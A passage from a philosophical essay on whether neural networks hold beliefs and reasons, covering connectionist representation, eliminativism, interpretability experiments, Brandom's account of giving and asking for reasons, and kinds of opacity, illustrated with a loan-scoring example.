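The connectionist Paul Smolensky replied that a network's states can have structure without containing separate symbols, and in 1990 he published a general method for building such states. A small example shows how it works. Let the pattern for John be (2, 1) and the pattern for Mary (1, 3). The role of lover has the pattern (1, 1), and the role of the person loved has (1, −1). To put someone in a role, one multiplies each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. Adding the two results gives the whole thought:

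- John loves Mary: (2, 2, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 3, −3) = (3, 1, 4, −2)
- Mary loves John: (1, 1, 3, 3) + (2, −2, 1, −1) = (3, −1, 4, 2)

The same four units can represent either "John loves Mary" or "Mary loves John", though no single unit stands for John or Mary. Averaging the values of the first two units, and then of the last two, gives a pair of numbers that identifies the lover: (2, 1) is John and (1, 3) is Mary.

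Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John's pattern is not present in the total, so it cannot cause anything. This objection seems hasty, because a later layer with the right weights could do the averaging and respond differently to John and to Mary. They also demanded that the system's design guarantee systematicity. Queloz observes that symbolic systems probably can't meet that demand either.

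Queloz also questions the inference from systematic thinking to inner symbols, using an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability both times, her grasp of what it is to be happy. On this view, thoughts have structure because thinkers can combine their abilities in many ways, and this structure implies nothing about how the brain stores thoughts.

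For decades, networks did badly on tests of systematicity that symbolic programs passed easily. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a training method that largely overcame this, and Queloz concludes that the old challenge is now much weaker. But a network could recombine ideas well and still have no identifiable state that is its belief about Mary.

### Two networks that learned about dogs, cats and fish

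Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, turned this possibility into an argument about whether beliefs exist. They began with how people ordinarily think of beliefs. On this ordinary view, someone can lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also play no part in an inference it would support. Suppose Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. People ordinarily think he could have inferred this from the fact about the hotel, the fact about the train, or both, and they assume that one of these answers is usually correct. Davidson's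 account of the reason someone acted on relies on the same assumption.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The training set had ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences outside the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

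They trained Network B in the same way, but added a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a database, one could point to the extra entry. Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences was the place where Network B stored the fact about fish eggs. Ramsey and colleagues argued as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each of which can cause one inference and play no part in another.
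2. Whenever a network like A gives an answer, many weights and units contribute, and each of them helps to store many sentences.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one particular sentence helped to cause the answer.
4. So if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs as common sense conceives of them.

Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs. Its defenders compare beliefs to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that eliminativism would follow if networks of this kind were the correct account of human memory. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same argument to conclude that human memory works differently.

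Their argument applies even to a network that a person can follow completely. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights, plus a constant for each hidden and output unit, and a patient person could check all its answers by hand. If the argument is sound, that person would understand the network completely and still not find the belief behind an answer. Step 3 of the argument from opacity would then be true in a stronger sense than the one that rests on the size of modern networks. But the 1988 argument would also apply to a loan officer whose memory worked the same way, so it would give no grounds for trusting her reasons over a network's.

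The argument also applies only to what a system has stored. However the scorer stores what it has learned, the bank can still vary inputs such as Lucie's debts and postcode one at a time. The argument casts doubt on whether the scorer holds general beliefs, such as that people with high debts rarely repay, and whether one of these led to the refusal.

### Separate causes in shared weights

One objection is that a belief is the pattern of values the hidden units take when the network processes a sentence. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it. A critic can say instead that the belief is the network's lasting disposition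 to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so we cannot say that one was active and another idle.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked this last step. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if certain units and connections are active, everything encoded in them must be active too, and they built a network as a counterexample.

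A simpler case than theirs shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a single unit with two weights computes how strongly Clouseau suspects the butler. A reminder of the hotel sets its two inputs to (1, 1), and a reminder of the train sets them to (1, −1). Clouseau stores the hotel fact by adding 0.5 to both weights. He stores the train fact by adding 0.3 to the first weight and subtracting 0.3 from the second. The weights are now 0.8 and 0.2, and each holds part of both facts. A reminder of the hotel produces a suspicion of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Erasing the train fact changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 but leaves the suspicion at 1. Erasing the hotel fact instead changes the weights to 0.3 and −0.3, and the suspicion falls to 0. So the hotel fact caused the suspicion and the train fact did not, although both weights were in use throughout.

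A defender of the original argument can object that facts that can be separated this neatly were never truly distributed. But Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden code that kept the facts separate, and the example contains such a code. It does not show that trained networks contain one. The example works because the two reminders were chosen so that the train fact's contributions cancel out, and in a real network they may cancel only partly. People would then have to say how much each belief contributed.

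According to Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), the philosopher Andy Clark held that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. This test needs no inner code. For example, someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there was a crash, but she would have dialled whether or not she believed that cats have fur.

Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose the fact about the train led him to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that his belief about the train played no part. The same problem affects the bank's experiment with Lucie's file. If her debts and her postcode would each be enough for a refusal, changing either one alone makes no difference, and the bank may wrongly conclude that neither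 mattered. An experimenter can sometimes avoid this problem in a network, though not in a detective, by removing one state while holding the others at their values from the original run, so that no other state can take its place.

### Beliefs without inner items

Other philosophers denied that common sense requires separate inner states. On Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. Stich acknowledges that, if this is right, no discovery about the mechanism could show that a creature which behaves appropriately lacks beliefs. Radu Bogdan similarly describes everyday talk of beliefs as a social practice for using information about other people, with no commitment to how minds are built. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that nobody concludes there are no tables just because quantum physics does not vindicate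 the ordinary idea of a table.

These replies protect beliefs, but, as with the vain man at the shop, Dennett's definition gives no ground for choosing between two beliefs that would lead to the same behaviour. This matters little when we ask whether Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed, but a great deal when he says "I realised because of the train" and we want to know whether that is true.

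Stich himself soon lost confidence in eliminativism. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets but was still talking about real things, whereas phlogiston does not exist. To show that beliefs are like phlogiston, an eliminativist has to explain when a mistaken theory refers to something and when it refers to nothing. Stich came to think that this question often has no definite answer. Even if common sense is badly mistaken about beliefs, then, it may be neither true nor false that they don't exist.

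### Chalmers on logging a system's thoughts

Researchers can now look for particular beliefs in networks far larger than Network A. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that they should look for whole propositions and for the system's attitude to each one. If they find only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, they can't tell whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the attitude, since a system may represent that lenders often refuse a certain group because it has learned that this happens, or because bringing it about is one of its goals.

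Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities. An entry for a chess program might record that it aims to win and assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square. A fuller version, which he calls reason logging, would also record which earlier states contributed substantially to later ones. Such a log for Clouseau would show whether he reasoned from the hotel or from the train. To avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows the entries to be "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have.

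Existing methods do parts of this job. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the model's internal values for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original values piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the values just before the output, certain values in a middle layer mattered most. When researchers altered that layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead, it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

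This comes close to picking out one stored fact in a network and asking what it does, which Ramsey and colleagues thought senseless. But the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". Anyone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could make the connection in both directions, so the researchers had changed something narrower than a belief.

In another experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal values whether a given square held a black or a white piece. The probe succeeded, but a network can contain information without using it. So the researchers chose a square that held a black piece and changed the internal values to those associated with a white piece there. The network then made moves better suited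 to a board with a white piece on that square, which is much stronger evidence than the probe's success that the network was using a representation of the board.

Both methods require the researcher to decide in advance which proposition to look for. A log would also have to contain propositions that nobody had thought of, and Chalmers says there are no broad and reliable techniques yet for producing one.

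### Units as reasons for and against

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) present their method as a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They treat each unit in a network as a reason that counts for some propositions and against others, and they calculate how strongly it does so.

The calculation starts from a set of sample cases. A unit's "reasons vector" is simply the list of values that the unit takes in those cases. Suppose a lender has four past applicants, two who repaid and two who did not, and a certain unit takes the values 2 and 1 for those who repaid and 0 for the other two. One applicant is picked at random, so the odds that she repaid are 1 to 1. The method then multiplies the probability of each case by e raised to the unit's value, where e is about 2.718. This gives the cases relative weights of 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, and the odds that she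 repaid rise to 10.11 to 2, or about 5.05. The strength of the reason is

½ × log(new odds ÷ old odds) = ½ × log 5.05 ≈ 0.81.

A negative result would mean the unit counts against repayment. The same unit can have a different strength for every other proposition about the applicants, so the method can describe units that respond to several things. One interprets a group of units by adding their vectors.

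Hornischer and Leitgeb tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy. They calculated the strengths from 1,024 images and found that they were mostly weak in the early layers and strong in the later ones. They then tested whether the strengths predicted the network's behaviour. For each digit, they took the 20 units in a layer of 128 that counted most strongly against it, and changed their values when the network was given an image of that digit. For every digit except 1, the network always stopped giving the correct answer. This is limited evidence, because a large enough disturbance can spoil any answer. In a harder test, they tried to make the network output a particular digit that wasn't in the image, by changing the units that counted most strongly for that digit. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

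They also trained a second network to have stronger reasons for its correct answers. It was just as accurate, and success rates in the harder test rose to between 60 and 80 per cent for every digit. When they added a large amount of noise designed to cause errors, the second network classified 44.6 per cent of images correctly, against 27.1 per cent for an ordinarily trained one. A different way of training for reasons improved results in the harder test even more but did not protect against this noise, so having better reasons in this sense does not by itself make a network more robust.

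Finally, they used a small language model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Among the 896 positions in its last layer, they reversed the five that counted most strongly for a positive classification and neutralised the five that counted most strongly against it. This turned correct positive classifications negative in 97.9 per cent of cases, and a similar change turned negative ones positive in 98.6 per cent. Because the model had only two possible answers, any change that disrupted one would produce the other. But similar interventions also made the model's free comments on the film *Titanic* noticeably warmer or colder, which disruption alone would not explain.

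These units are reasons in two respects: their values are evidence for a proposition, and they influence the answer. But they lack a ground that a person could assess. Someone who asks why an image shows a 3 wants to hear something about the image, such as that it has two curves open to the left, not that a certain unit counts for its being a 3 with a strength of 2.36. The method can measure how strongly a unit counts for a proposition about curves, but only if a researcher thinks of that proposition and labels the sample images accordingly. Hornischer and Leitgeb also say that others still need to test the method on bigger models and harder tasks.

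### Queloz's demand for a coherent body of thought

Queloz distinguishes between not understanding a network's mechanism and what he calls rational opacity, which is not understanding how an output was derived and why anyone should accept it. He thinks that users mostly care about rational opacity, and that reducing it takes a more demanding kind of systematicity than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. A system's outputs should be consistent with one another, support one another, leave no obvious gaps, and follow from a few general principles. People do not fully meet this standard either, but they usually try to resolve a contradiction when someone points it out. Queloz argues that a system that showed no tendency to do so would stop looking like a thinker at all.

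People can check much of this without looking inside the network. Suppose the bank prints "debts too high" under Lucie's refusal and approves another applicant whose file is the same except for higher debts. The bank then owes her a better explanation, whatever the scorer's weights are. But a consistent explanation can still be unfaithful, since the bank could write a program that finds a respectable principle to fit each of the scorer's outputs and keeps those principles consistent.

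Finding out why the scorer refused Lucie requires experiments on it, and the work on Othello and the Eiffel Tower shows that such experiments can succeed even when a network spreads its information over many weights. So step 3 is false if it means that nobody can ever identify, in terms people understand, an internal state that helped produce a deep network's output. These results weaken but do not refute a more modest version, which says that nobody can yet give a full account of this kind for a typical output of a large network. An engineer might discover that an internal state tracking Lucie's postcode contributed to the refusal, but the engineer would have to suspect the postcode first and could not promise Lucie that nothing else had counted against her.

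## 1994 to 2008: Brandom's account of reasons as moves in a social practice

The American philosopher Robert Brandom looks for reasons in how speakers interact, whereas the researchers behind the Othello and Eiffel Tower experiments look for them among a network's internal values. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he turned Sellars's idea of the space of reasons into a detailed theory of how people make claims, rely on each other's claims and challenge them. On this theory, a remark gives a reason because of its standing among the speakers, and one can describe that standing without describing anybody's brain. Most of the later dispute about machines and reasons uses Brandom's vocabulary.

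### Commitment and entitlement

Suppose Ana tells Ben that the last bus leaves at ten. According to Brandom, she thereby commits herself to this claim and to whatever follows from it, including that nobody can catch a bus at eleven. She also licenses Ben to rely on the claim, so he can plan his evening around it or repeat it to Carla. In return, Ana must give a reason if someone challenges her. If Carla asks Ben how he knows, he can send her to Ana, who has to show she is entitled to the claim or give it up.

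A person can have a commitment without an entitlement, as Ana does if she was only guessing, or an entitlement without a commitment, as Ben does until he repeats what she told him. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom also distinguishes whether a speaker was entitled to an assertion from whether the assertion is true. Ana may have read the current timetable carefully and still be wrong because the driver has fallen ill, and a guess may turn out to be right.

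If every claim needed a reason before anyone could make it, nobody could make a first claim, because the reason would be another claim. Brandom avoids this regress by treating speakers as entitled to their claims until someone challenges them. People normally grant one another claims such as "I have ten fingers" without asking for support. Challengers can also owe reasons. If Carla challenges someone by saying that the last bus leaves at nine, she has made a claim of her own and may have to defend it.

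Brandom uses the same materials to explain knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally said that someone knows something if she believes it, has a justification for it, and it is true. In an article of 1995, Brandom replaces these conditions with three attitudes on the part of whoever calls her a knower. When Carla says that Ana knows the last bus leaves at ten, Carla

- attributes a commitment to Ana, which corresponds to belief;
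- attributes an entitlement to her, which corresponds to justification;
- undertakes the same commitment herself, which corresponds to truth.

If Carla has heard that the driver is ill, she can grant that Ana made the claim and had good grounds for it, but refuse to make it herself. She will then say that Ana thinks she knows. Brandom concludes that knowledge is a social status, because understanding it requires two points of view, here Ana's and Carla's.

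### The parrot and the concept user

Iron rusts in damp air but not in dry air, and a thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold. Both respond reliably to their surroundings, but nobody thinks that either has the concept of damp or cold. In a passage that Sarkar (2018) quotes in *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, Brandom asks the harder question of what distinguishes a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" when it sees red things from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances.

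Brandom answers that the person can use the remark in reasoning. She knows that a red thing is coloured, that a scarlet thing is red, and that a thing that is red all over is not green. The parrot does not treat "that's red" as a reason for any other claim, or as ruling any out. If someone taught it to say "that's green" as well, it might say both about the same ball without seeming to notice the conflict.

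The inferences that belong to a concept can depend on local custom. Eppler and Heil, in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models*, illustrate Brandom's view with a child who gets a present in red paper and infers that it must be her birthday. Speakers do not need logical vocabulary to make such inferences. Someone can infer "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" by relying on the meanings of "west" and "east", even before she has learned to use "if" and "then".

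Words like "if" let people state an inference that they previously only made, so that others can dispute it. Brandom's title, *Making It Explicit*, refers to this. His example is "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans, whose users moved from "he is German" to "he is cruel". Once they have to say "if someone is German, he is cruel", others can challenge the inference. A lender's scorer might likewise lower the score of everybody in Lucie's postcode for years before someone puts the pattern into words and asks what postcodes have to do with repayment. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, see a parallel with explainable AI, the attempt to show people how automated systems reach their decisions. They think both projects try to bring out inferential commitments that are implicit in a practice, which for explainable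 AI means commitments in decisions that affect people's life in common.

Brandom draws a firm line between creatures that apply concepts and everything else. His reply to a critic, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000), says that a central task of *Making It Explicit* is to separate the game of giving and asking for reasons from other practices and from the behaviour of merely natural things. But the line does not depend on what a speaker is made of. Brandom calls his position conceptual pragmatism, "broadly, a form of functionalism", because it explains knowing that something is so through knowing how to do something. He defines a claim, though, by what entitles someone to make it, what else it commits her to, and what it rules out, rather than by causes and effects.

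He also allows that a person can know something without being able to say how. An expert on Central American pottery can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by sight, but cannot name any feature she goes by. She does not trust this ability and waits for microscopic and chemical tests before she reports anything. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions nearly always agree with the tests, so they can reasonably say that she knew a fragment was Toltec before the results came in. The process behind her judgement is as hidden from her and her colleagues as the workings of a deep network. Unlike the parrot, she knows what follows from a fragment's being Toltec. Brandom thinks that reliability can take the place of reasons in cases like hers, but that someone who never gave or understood reasons could not know anything.

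### A disputed diagnosis

An imaginary case shows how Brandom's participants keep score. A system examines a photograph of a mole and outputs "This lesion is benign." A doctor asks why. The system outputs "It is an even brown all over." The doctor looks through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifying lens, and says there is a blue-white patch at one edge, which can be a sign of melanoma. The system then outputs "I withdraw the diagnosis. The lesion has a blue-white patch and needs a biopsy."

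A medical student is listening. Suppose that she treats the system as a speaker, considers an even colour good enough as a first reason, and trusts the doctor's eyes. Her score after each remark looks like this:

| After | System's commitments | System's entitlements | Doctor's commitments | Doctor's entitlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis | benign | benign, by default | none | benign, on the system's authority |
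| The doctor's question | benign, with a reason now due | none until it supplies a reason | none | none |
| The system's reason | benign; even brown | benign; even brown | none | benign; even brown, on the system's authority |
| The doctor's finding | benign; even brown | none | blue-white patch | blue-white patch |
| The withdrawal | blue-white patch; needs a biopsy | blue-white patch; needs a biopsy | blue-white patch | blue-white patch; needs a biopsy |

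The doctor's question suspends the system's entitlement, but the commitment stays in place until the system withdraws it. The question also commits the doctor to nothing. Brandom's basic model contains only assertions and the inferences people draw from them, so it has no separate place for questions. Millson (2014), in *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons*, argues that any practice that counts as a language must include asking questions. If he is right, a community whose members only made assertions would not be giving and asking for reasons.

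The doctor's finding challenges the diagnosis more seriously than her question does. In Brandom's terms, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, and nobody can be entitled to say that a mole is evenly brown while accepting that it has a blue-white patch. The diagnosis therefore loses its only support, although the mole may still be harmless. The system could have defended its diagnosis by suggesting that the patch was a blue naevus, a type of harmless mole, but that claim would have needed a reason of its own.

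This is only the student's score. A listener who knew that the doctor's lens was scratched might have left the system's entitlements unchanged and expected the doctor to look again. On Brandom's account, every participant keeps score on all the others, and there is no official score to check theirs against. Participants settle disagreements about the score by giving more reasons.

None of the entries in the table mentions an internal state, so the student could fill them in without knowing whether she was listening to a network, a person or a very long list of stored replies. The entries also leave open whether the colour of the mole produced the diagnosis. Suppose the system had instead responded to the absence of a ruler, which doctors tend to include in the photograph when a mole worries them. "It is an even brown all over" would still have earned the system the same entitlement. If the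 student asked what had led to the diagnosis, the system's answer would be a new claim with its own entry in the score. To defend that claim, somebody would need evidence about the process behind the diagnosis, perhaps from adding a ruler to the photograph and running the system again.

### Two mistakes about rules

The score is stated in words such as "owes" and "entitled", which concern what speakers ought to do or may do. Brandom therefore has to explain how moves can be correct or incorrect at all, and he begins by rejecting two simple answers.

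Regularism is the view that a rule is only a regularity in what people do. Brandom objects that any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. Suppose a pupil has written 2, 4, 6, 8. These numbers fit the formula 2n, which gives 10 as the fifth number. They also fit

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

because the added product is zero for each of the first four numbers. For the fifth it is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so this formula gives 34. Whether the pupil writes 10 or 34, she has continued a regularity, and nothing in her past behaviour picks out one of these answers as the mistake. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering problem, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants.

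A regularist might look at the teacher as well and say that an answer is wrong if the teacher is disposed to punish it. But the teacher's past corrections also fit many regularities, and teachers sometimes punish right answers. The same difficulty arises for a trained network, because the scorer's own behaviour cannot show which of its outputs are errors. The training program counts an output as an error only because the lender decided to compare the outputs with the record of who repaid.

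Regulism is the view that a rule is always an explicit instruction, and that acting correctly means following it. Brandom objects, following Wittgenstein, that someone has to apply the instruction and can do so correctly or incorrectly. A clinic may tell its staff to refer every suspicious mole, but they also need to know which moles are suspicious. If the clinic issues a second instruction to explain the first, the staff can misapply that one too. At some point people must be able to apply an instruction correctly without consulting another. A computer escapes this regress because its circuits carry out each instruction without interpreting it. But the circuits' behavior is a regularity, so a regulist who appeals to it faces the gerrymandering problem again.

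Brandom concludes that the most basic norms are implicit in how people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf of the right kind. At first the others beat anyone who enters without a leaf. Later they might instead forbid the offender to attend a festival. This penalty changes what the offender is entitled to do, so describing it requires mentioning another norm. Brandom accepts that a full description of a linguistic practice will contain normative terms throughout, and does not try to reduce them to facts about behaviour.

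Brandom compares commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) argues that this comparison cannot be right and that it is doubtful whether commitment is a normative notion at all. One possible reason for the doubt is that Ana is committed to everything that follows from her claim about the bus, including many things that will never cross her mind. It is hard to say what she does wrong by never thinking of them, whereas someone who fails to repay a loan they are obliged to repay has done something wrong.

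### Artificial intelligence in *Between Saying and Doing*

Brandom discussed thinking machines at length in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He separates sentience, the capacity to feel and be aware of things, from sapience, the capacity to think and understand, and asks only about sapience. He takes the Turing test to be a test of whether a machine can talk in the full sense in which people do, and he accepts talk as a test of thought. On his view, thinking in this sense is something speakers do in using a language, and it requires no further process behind the talk.

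Brandom asks whether the ability to talk could be built from simpler abilities. A pupil who can multiply, subtract and compare two numbers can do long division once she learns which of these to do next in each case. Brandom restates the central claim of artificial intelligence in the same way, as the claim that an algorithm could produce the ability to talk by combining abilities that creatures without language might have. This version does not require thinkers to manipulate symbols in their heads, so it does not depend on whether Fodor or the connectionists were right about that.

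Brandom doubts the claim because of the frame problem. When Inspector Clouseau learns that the village hotel is closed, he should change his mind about the butler's story but not about the price of coal. Any of his other beliefs could turn out to be relevant, alone or in combination. Someone with only a hundred beliefs has 2^100 combinations of them, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so Clouseau cannot check them all and has to ignore nearly all of them without missing the relevant ones.

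Jerry Fodor illustrated the problem with an invented property. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator was switched on, so he could turn every particle in the universe into a fridgeon by switching it on. People who can talk can define any number of such properties, and they know to ignore them. According to Brandom, a creature without language cannot respond to such properties, so it cannot already have the skill of ignoring the right ones. An algorithm that starts from the abilities of these creatures would therefore lack a skill it needs. This is a reason for doubt but not a proof, since the skill might be made up of simpler ones that nobody has thought of.

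Brandom describes another route from simple abilities to complex ones, which he calls training. Someone who can draw a stick figure may learn to draw a passable human being by practising and being corrected, even though nobody can write down a procedure for getting from one to the other. Children acquire their first language in roughly this way. Perini-Santos and Barth argue that the frame problem defeats Brandom's attempt to explain linguistic practices through algorithms, and that his appeal to training brings him close to neural networks. They do not think this rescues the framework of *Between Saying and Doing*.

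Language models also owe their fluency in conversation to training, and that training makes them opaque. But if Brandom is right about training, this opacity is normal for speakers, because nobody can break a human being's ability to talk into a sequence of simpler steps either. An argument that disqualifies a system because no one can state the steps behind its talk would therefore disqualify human speakers too.

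### Step 2 and the scorekeeper's inside

On Brandom's theory, step 2 of the argument from opacity looks false, because people can assess an output without knowing what inside the system produced it. The student knew nothing about the system's weights, but she judged that an even colour supported the diagnosis and that the blue-white patch took this support away. The pottery expert's colleagues likewise assessed her claims without knowing anything about her visual system.

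However, the student's generosity is not enough to make the system a participant. People could treat a thermostat as having made claims about the temperature, but it would never answer a challenge, and they would soon be supplying both sides of the conversation. Brandom also requires more than Dennett does. He points out that the people who ascribe beliefs to a chess computer must have beliefs of their own, and he does not want to explain those by appeal to yet another observer. So he starts from a community whose members all keep score on one another. To belong to it, the system would have to keep track of what the doctor had committed herself to and was entitled to. Its withdrawal is some evidence that it did. But Eppler and Heil deny that language models keep score, because the models' weights do not change during a conversation, even if the text of the conversation remains available to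 them.

Critics can object that this is behaviourism in a new form. Everything the student enters in her table depends on what the speakers say and do. Block's look-up machine could produce the same remarks, since its tape would include this conversation. If the machine counts as a participant, then it has the standing of a reasoner under Brandom's theory, although Block compared it with a toaster. If it does not, the theory seems to need a condition on what goes on inside a speaker, which the score does not record.

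The word "behaviourism" is not quite fair to Brandom, because his argument against regularism is meant to show that no set of dispositions amounts to a norm. He could also say that the look-up machine's commitments belong to the programmers who wrote its sentences, much as Jones's chess moves belong to the two grandmasters he copies. But this reply depends on knowing how the machine works, which the student could not learn from the conversation alone. It also does not apply to the version of Block's machine in which the tapes came about by accident.

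Keeping score does require internal states of some kind. In a conversation about ten claims, a speaker may have a commitment to each claim, an entitlement to it, both or neither. That makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible scores for one speaker, ignoring the fact that some claims exclude others. A scorekeeper must be able to respond differently to many of these scores, for instance by challenging a claim that lacks support and relying on the same claim once it has some. Something in her therefore has to change with each remark and affect what she does next. This is a functionalist condition, like the one that separated the two designs of the odd-and-even device, and a system can meet it even if nobody understands how it does so. Checking that it does requires evidence that the system tracks the score over many unfamiliar conversations, which is much less than step 2 requires.

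Critics will object that a scorekeeper's attitudes require understanding. When the villagers beat a man who entered the hut without a leaf, they are enforcing a norm only if they take him to have done wrong. If they merely tend to hit people who lack leaves, the beating is just another regularity. Brandom cannot explain the difference by saying that the villagers understand what they are doing, because he wants to explain understanding through practices like theirs. He can only insist that the correct description of them is normative from the start. So his theory offers no independent test for distinguishing a system that holds the doctor to her claims from one that has only learned to produce the matching responses. A complete and readable account of the system's weights would not provide such a test either, just as a complete account of the villagers' muscles and nerves would not show that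 the man had broken a rule.

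## From 2009: what exactly is hidden in an opaque network

On Brandom's theory, a listener can judge a system's reasons without knowing anything about its weights. She needs evidence about the process only if she asks what really led to an answer. How hard that evidence is to get depends on what people don't know about the network and which people don't know it. Philosophers of science have distinguished several kinds of opacity since 2009, and only some of them make reasons harder to assess.

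### Humphreys on relevant elements

Many of these discussions start from a definition the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in a paper on computer simulations, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. The lender's two-unit network is opaque to a loan officer until she sees its weights and works through the arithmetic. The ten-layer scorer that refused Lucie is a candidate for essential opacity, since nobody could take in what all its connections do together.

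Philosophers disagree about how strong this impossibility is. Humphreys says that most simulations are so fast and complex that no group of people can in practice reproduce or understand them. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), replies that speed is irrelevant, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards. Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), takes the impossibility to depend on a person's limited time, money and computing power, so that better methods of analysis could make some opaque systems less opaque.

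The word "relevant" in the definition matters most for the argument from opacity. Humphreys says that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process and can vary between people. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention. He also mentions an old dispute over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real.

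So the definition cannot establish step 2, the claim that people must know what inside a system produced an output before they can assess that output as resting on reasons. Someone who follows Brandom can admit that she knows none of the scorer's weights but still deny that any of them is relevant to whether high debts are a good ground for refusing credit. To call the scorer opaque *for this purpose*, her opponent has to assume that the weights are relevant, which is what step 2 claims. The case is different if she asks whether Lucie's debts actually led to the refusal, because that is a question about the process.

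Humphreys's definition also requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements, so a single gap makes a process opaque. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity Thought Through*, treats opacity as a matter of degree. He calls a method opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits Lucie's situation better, because if the bank discovers that her postcode lowered her score, it has made the scorer less opaque, even if it cannot account for everything else that contributed.

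### Opaque to whom, and about what

Jenna Burrell (2016) separated three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists as secrecy on the part of companies or states, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Lucie could face all three. The bank may refuse to let her see the scorer, though a court could order it to. She may not know how to read the scorer, but she could hire an engineer who does. If the engineer has full access and still cannot explain the refusal, the obstacle is scale and complexity. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell traces this kind of opacity to a mismatch between the way machine learning adjusts many numbers at once and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which affects users and the people whose data a system processes, from "standard" opacity, which affects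 experts as well.

According to step 3, *nobody* can know what produced a deep network's output. Only scale supports this claim, since secrecy hides a network only from outsiders. In practice, though, secrecy may do more harm. An engineer who can run the ten-layer scorer can test it by changing Lucie's postcode and seeing whether her score changes. If the bank used the two-unit network but kept it secret, nobody outside the bank could run even this test, and Lucie could not check the sentence "debts too high".

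Zednik adds that people who deal with the same system need to know different things about it. His example, which he takes from work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, is also a system that assesses loan applicants:

- The teller who enters an applicant's details needs to know the format for a date of birth.
- The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that a risk value of 0.794 is fairly high.
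- The applicant needs to know which factors counted against her.
- A regulator needs to know whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with high risk.
- An engineer who wants to change the system's behaviour needs to know which internal variables produce it.

A list of weights would be of little use to any of these people, except perhaps the engineer. Zednik concludes that making a system transparent to several of them involves "looking out" at the environment in which it learned and operates, rather than looking inside it. He also allows that the relevant elements of a system may include reasons, as well as physical structures and mathematical facts.

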